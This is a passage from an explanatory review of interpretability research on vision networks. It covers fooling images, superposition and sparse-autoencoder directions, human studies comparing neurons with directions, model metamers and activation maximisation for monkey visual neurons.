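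In one version, the program altered the pixels directly, starting from noise. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.6%, but 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. These images looked like television static. In the other version, a small separate network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. The median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for ordinary photographs, and many images scored 99.99%. A third method, gradient ascent on the category's probability, also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

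Softmax only compares a category's score with the scores of the other categories, so a confidence of 99% doesn't mean that the image closely resembles the category. If the other 999 categories all score 0, a score of 11.5 is enough, since e^11.5 / (e^11.5 + 999) is about 0.99. A few strong cues can produce that score without a whole object in the image.

Many of the patterned images contained such cues. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball image had red stitching on white, and the remote control image had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues observe that once people know the category, they can often begin to see why the network chose it. For hidden units, nobody can give the viewer the right word, so some images that people call meaningless might make sense to them with a hint.

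Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that the network learned to separate categories, not to judge whether an image looks like a photograph. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by one measurement, x, which is about −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, and calculates the probability of "dog" as σ(5x). An ordinary dog, with x = 1, gets 99.3%. An image with x = 10 gets almost exactly 100%, although no photograph of a dog has an x near 10.

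The researchers tested the images on other networks to see whether they worked only on the one they were made for. When two copies of AlexNet differed only in their random initial weights, the second copy assigned the same category as the first to 64% of the images. AlexNet assigned the same category as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images made for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet assigned the same category as AlexNet to 17.3% of those made for AlexNet. Random choice among 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. Some of the images therefore contain cues that different networks learn from the same photographs, but most don't carry over to a network with another design.

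Retraining on fooling images made AlexNet harder to fool, but 15 rounds of it made no difference for a network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as an extra category and retrained AlexNet. New images evolved to fool the retrained network got a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. But the retrained network also put 45 out of 70 recognisable pictures in the fooling category. People had evolved these pictures on a website that used the same kind of pattern-generating network as the fooling images, so AlexNet had apparently learned to detect that style of picture.

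These experiments concern output units, whose categories we know. For a hidden unit, the simplest test of this explanation is to show people the natural images that activate it most. If they agree on a theme in those images but recognise nothing in the optimised image, the problem is how the optimised image was made. Researchers can also repeat the search with a different image prior. If a recognisable image activates the unit just as strongly, the unrecognisable image was only one of several that could.

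Researchers could also test whether the strange pattern matters in ordinary photographs by slightly blurring the photographs that activate the unit most. Blurring removes fine patterns but leaves objects visible. If the unit's activation falls sharply, and by more than that of other units in the layer, the unit probably depends on fine detail in photographs as well. The static-like image would then be a fair indication of what the unit responds to, even though people can't recognise anything in it.

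### Units that respond to several things

Optimised images are a poor way to show that a unit responds to several things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that feature visualisation wasn't designed to show several concepts at once.

Top photographs are more useful here. According to *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), researchers can identify a polysemantic neuron by checking whether its top photographs fall into conceptually very different groups. This check depends on what the observer notices. The top photographs of the invented teapot unit might show taps, trombones and swans, which would look like three unrelated groups to anyone who missed the curved tube they share.

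A stronger test is to separate the supposed parts and study each one. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels* describes a way to replace a polysemantic channel with several channels that each respond to one concept. Researchers can then compute an image for each new channel. If people recognise these images but not the original one, the mixture probably confused them.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents fur as (1, 0), wheels as (0, 1) and writing as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron outputs 1 for fur and 0.7 for writing, so no single word describes what it responds to. A picture with some fur and some wheels could also produce (0.7, 0.7), and the network could mistake it for writing. This will seldom happen if fur and wheels rarely appear together.

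In this example each feature has its own direction in the layer's activity, but writing doesn't have its own neuron. Researchers therefore began to study directions instead of neurons, and sparse autoencoders are the most common way to find them. The autoencoder approximates the layer's activity, h, as

h ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where each w is a direction and each z is the strength of that feature, with only a few of the z values above zero at a time. It could describe writing as 0.7 of fur plus 0.7 of wheels, but that uses two features. Learning (0.7, 0.7) as a direction of its own takes only one. The limit on active features thus encourages the autoencoder to find directions that stand for one thing.

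### Are directions easier to recognise than neurons?

In a small pilot in 2026, Zhou and colleagues, who developed the diffusion-based method EnergyDPS, compared 100 random neurons with 100 random features from a convolutional version of DINOv3. They made four images for each neuron and feature with the same method. The language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set of four images shared a concept, from 1 to 4. The researchers counted a score above 2.5 as a success.

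| | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Sparse features | 2.90 | 74% |

The difference is large, and the image prior can't easily explain it because it was the same for both. But a single language model gave all the ratings behind it, and people rated only features. In the study's main experiment, the four human raters' average scores for EnergyDPS images of features ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. That spread is about twice the gap between neurons and features in the pilot, so the success rates could change a lot with a different rater, even if features still scored higher than neurons.

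Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three experiments in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* and analysed data from the 392 who passed their checks. The participants did a version of the two-choice task with photographs only, so the results are not evidence about optimised images.

The researchers studied 80 neurons in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG-16, and found a matching direction for each. They took the 300 photographs that most activated the neuron and recorded the activity of its whole layer. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activity, A, as the product of two smaller tables:

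A ≈ ZDᵀ, with every entry of Z and D at least zero

D contained ten directions, and Z gave the strength of each one in each photograph. The researchers chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. They preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder partly because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries. The activations they studied are never negative, so the layer could never produce such a direction on its own.

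| | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the versions with matched categories, the negative reference photographs came from the same ImageNet categories as the positive ones, or from related ones. This made it harder to answer by elimination, although the researchers thought it only partly solved the problem. The gap between neurons and directions for ResNet-50 then widened from about 5 points to 9. After a correction for guessing, people got the answer from the references in about 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for directions.

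In both networks, people tended to score higher on directions from deeper layers, but the researchers found no reliable trend with depth for neurons. They also estimated how sensitive the network's category score was to each neuron and direction. The directions mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG-16, so the patterns that people found clear also affected the networks' category scores.

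People did about equally well on the neurons of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but scored 3.6 points higher on ResNet-50's directions than on VGG-16's. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more neurons, which suggests more superposition. If so, tests of single neurons understate how much of ResNet-50 people can understand.

The design favours directions in one way, because Colin and colleagues chose the most common of ten patterns in a neuron's photographs but didn't make a similar choice among neurons. They showed that separating out the main pattern in a neuron's photographs makes the task easier, as we would expect if many neurons are polysemantic. This doesn't establish that a typical direction from a dictionary for the whole layer is clearer than a typical neuron, and such directions had shown no advantage on the Machine Interpretability Score.

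### Features without an everyday name

Someone may understand what a unit responds to without being able to put it into words. To detect this, researchers can compare how well people describe a unit with how well they do on a task that needs no words. If people can point to the part of a new photograph that the unit responds to, but give vague or conflicting descriptions of it, a likely reason they saw no object in the unit's image is that they had no name for what it showed.

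In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used both kinds of task to study sparse autoencoder features from the final representations of six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. To choose features that matter, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's output and took the three features that contributed most to the classifier's decision on each of 559 photographs. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

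In the locating task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature appeared. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap of where the feature responds, and converted its rank among the pixels into a score. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

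so a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. If 70% of the pixels are below average and someone clicks on a pixel that outranks 94% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30, or 0.9. The table below gives these scores out of 100.

The researchers describe 0.5 as chance, but random clicks average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.5 only when m is 0.5. When m is 0.7, the average is 0.40. Heatmaps with one small bright spot usually have a high m, so the formula gives somewhat lower scores to features that respond in a small area.

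In the describing task, participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. To measure plausibility, the researchers used CLIP to compare the description with the most active parts of the feature's top photographs. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 for descriptions matched with the right features and averaged 0.19 for those matched with the wrong ones. To measure agreement, the researchers used a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature.

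| Network | Locating | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People did worse on all four newer networks than on ViT-B, which is about the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 ranked last on locating and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A network's features can therefore seem clear to people who misunderstand them.

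Colin and colleagues report weak correlations between confidence and the other measures, .34 for plausibility and .30 for agreement. These are probably correlations across individual features, because the rank correlations across the six networks, using the averages in the table, are about .26 and −.20. People may be slightly more confident about the features they describe well, but a network's average confidence is almost useless as a guide to how well people understand it.

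Networks whose features responded in small, well-defined areas scored higher on both tasks. The rank correlation was .91 for locating and .99 for plausibility. The formula penalises such features, so it can't explain their higher scores. The researchers found no significant relation between any of these scores and the networks' accuracy at classifying photographs, but with only six networks they could have missed a moderate one.

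The networks ranked similarly on the locating and describing tasks, so a shortage of words probably isn't the main reason some networks' features are harder to understand. Results varied more for individual features, and the researchers show some that people located well but described badly. These are the best candidates for features without a name. A low plausibility score doesn't prove that a feature has no name, because CLIP may fail to match a good description of an unusual texture with the right pictures. This is less of a concern when comparing networks than when judging single features, because rankings from six other scoring models mostly agreed with CLIP's.

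Participants always saw the optimised image together with photographs and heatmaps, so finding out whether the optimised image helped or misled them would have required a second group that saw only the photographs and heatmaps.

### Different images that produce the same activity

A network that recognises dogs has to ignore many differences between photographs, such as the dog's position and the lighting. It may also ignore differences that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), using images they call model metamers. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same.

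To make a metamer, the researchers ran a photograph, x₀, through a network and recorded the activity of every unit at one stage. They then started from random noise and changed it by gradient descent to reduce the distance

‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h is the activity at that stage, scaling the distance so that they could compare stages. This differs from making an optimised image because the search doesn't maximise any unit. If a unit outputs 3 for the photograph, the search tries to make it output 3 for the metamer, and a unit that outputs 0 should stay at 0. An unrecognisable metamer is therefore evidence about a whole stage of the network and does not identify what any one unit responds to.

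Each stage computes its activity from the previous one, so two images that match at one stage also match at all later stages and receive the same classification, even if they differ at earlier stages. A network can lose a difference between images by adding up neighbouring values. If a stage keeps only the sum of two pixels, 10 and 10 give the same result as 0 and 20, and no later stage can recover the difference.

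Feather and colleagues made metamers from several stages of five standard networks trained on ImageNet. They accepted a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the original photograph, and if the activity those two images produced matched far more closely than the activity produced by two random photographs. People saw an image, either a photograph or a metamer, followed by a patch of noise. They then chose one of 16 icons for the kind of object in the image, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

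People recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. People's accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The network classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Five more networks trained on larger collections gave the same result. Two networks that recognise spoken words also produced late-stage metamers that people mostly couldn't understand.

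The set of images that produce matching activity in the late stages always includes the original photograph, which is recognisable, so those stages don't respond only to noise. The search started from noise and found another image in the set. People's failure to recognise that image shows how varied the set is.

Feather and colleagues looked for kinds of training that would make metamers more recognisable. Networks trained without labels also produced metamers that were hard to recognise, so category labels aren't the cause. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help either. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to make the network fail, did help. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also produced the more helpful optimised images in the prediction experiments.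 But people still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than photographs.

A network's resistance to tiny changes in its input doesn't seem to explain how recognisable its metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of .31, p = .099). Two altered versions of AlexNet were also equally resistant, yet one had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at the middle stages. That version smoothed its activity before sampling it at wider intervals, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones.

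Feather and colleagues avoided image priors because a prior could hide the differences they wanted to find. When they did add a penalty for uneven images while generating AlexNet's metamers, people recognised more of the metamers, but fewer than when the network was adversarially trained.

People might also have metamers that nobody else would recognise, in which case having them wouldn't distinguish networks from people. Researchers can't test this because they would need access to all the activity at some stage of a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that such metamers can't be an unavoidable result of learning to recognise things, since changes to the networks' training and design made their metamers easier for people to recognise.

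Other networks provide a test of this explanation. Feather and colleagues gave the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to other networks, which generally failed to recognise them too. Across all the networks and stages, when people recognised a metamer well, other networks usually did too. Most of the differences a network discards are therefore peculiar to that network, rather than ones the task requires it to ignore.

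To apply the idea to a single unit, researchers would have to compare activity across the whole layer before it. Suppose an optimised image that looks like static and a photograph of a dog give the unit the same activation. If the layer's activity is also the same for both, no later unit can distinguish the two images. If the activity differs, the optimised image probably activates the unit through different processing than the photograph does. The comparison by Geirhos and colleagues suggests this is true of the GoogLeNet output units they tested, although they didn't search for the photograph that best matched each image.

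### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists have computed images for living neurons too, and these are just as hard to interpret. They can't use backpropagation, because they don't know how the neuron's connections turn an image into a response. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), short for "Extending DeepDream with real-time evolution for activation maximization", describes a method that needs only the neuron's response. A generator draws images from codes, a monkey sees them, and the program keeps and recombines the codes whose images made the neuron fire most.

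Earlier experiments had shown that the method can find images that strongly activate neurons in two parts of the macaque visual system, the primary visual cortex (V1) and the inferior temporal cortex. Because time for recording from neurons is scarce, Xiao and Kreiman tested the method more thoroughly on network units, showing each unit 10,000 images. CaffeNet's goldfish unit reached an activation of 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and 72.42 for the computed image. Computed images beat the best photograph for most units in nearly every layer they tested.

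The photograph known to excite a neuron most may therefore be far from the image that would excite it most. But searches from different random starts gave visibly different images with similar activations. When Xiao and Kreiman blended the codes of two such images, the halfway image excited units in the later layers less than either original did. Such a unit might respond to two separate things, or to one thing that the generator can't draw in an intermediate form. It is even harder to find out which for a living neuron, because nobody can inspect the whole layer or show it a million photographs.

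Because recording time is limited, Lad and colleagues used computer models of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area. The pictures they generated from verbal descriptions strongly activated the V1 models as reliably as the V4 models, while randomly chosen photographs strongly activated only about 10% of the modelled neurons.

Lad and colleagues also described what makes each neuron respond least. Pictures made from these descriptions pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to photographs, but only 56% of V1 neurons. The researchers suggest that language may lack words for some of the simple patterns that suppress V1 neurons. The lower V1 figure could also come from errors in the descriptions, the pictures or the models' predictions, which the researchers didn't check by showing the new pictures to the monkeys.
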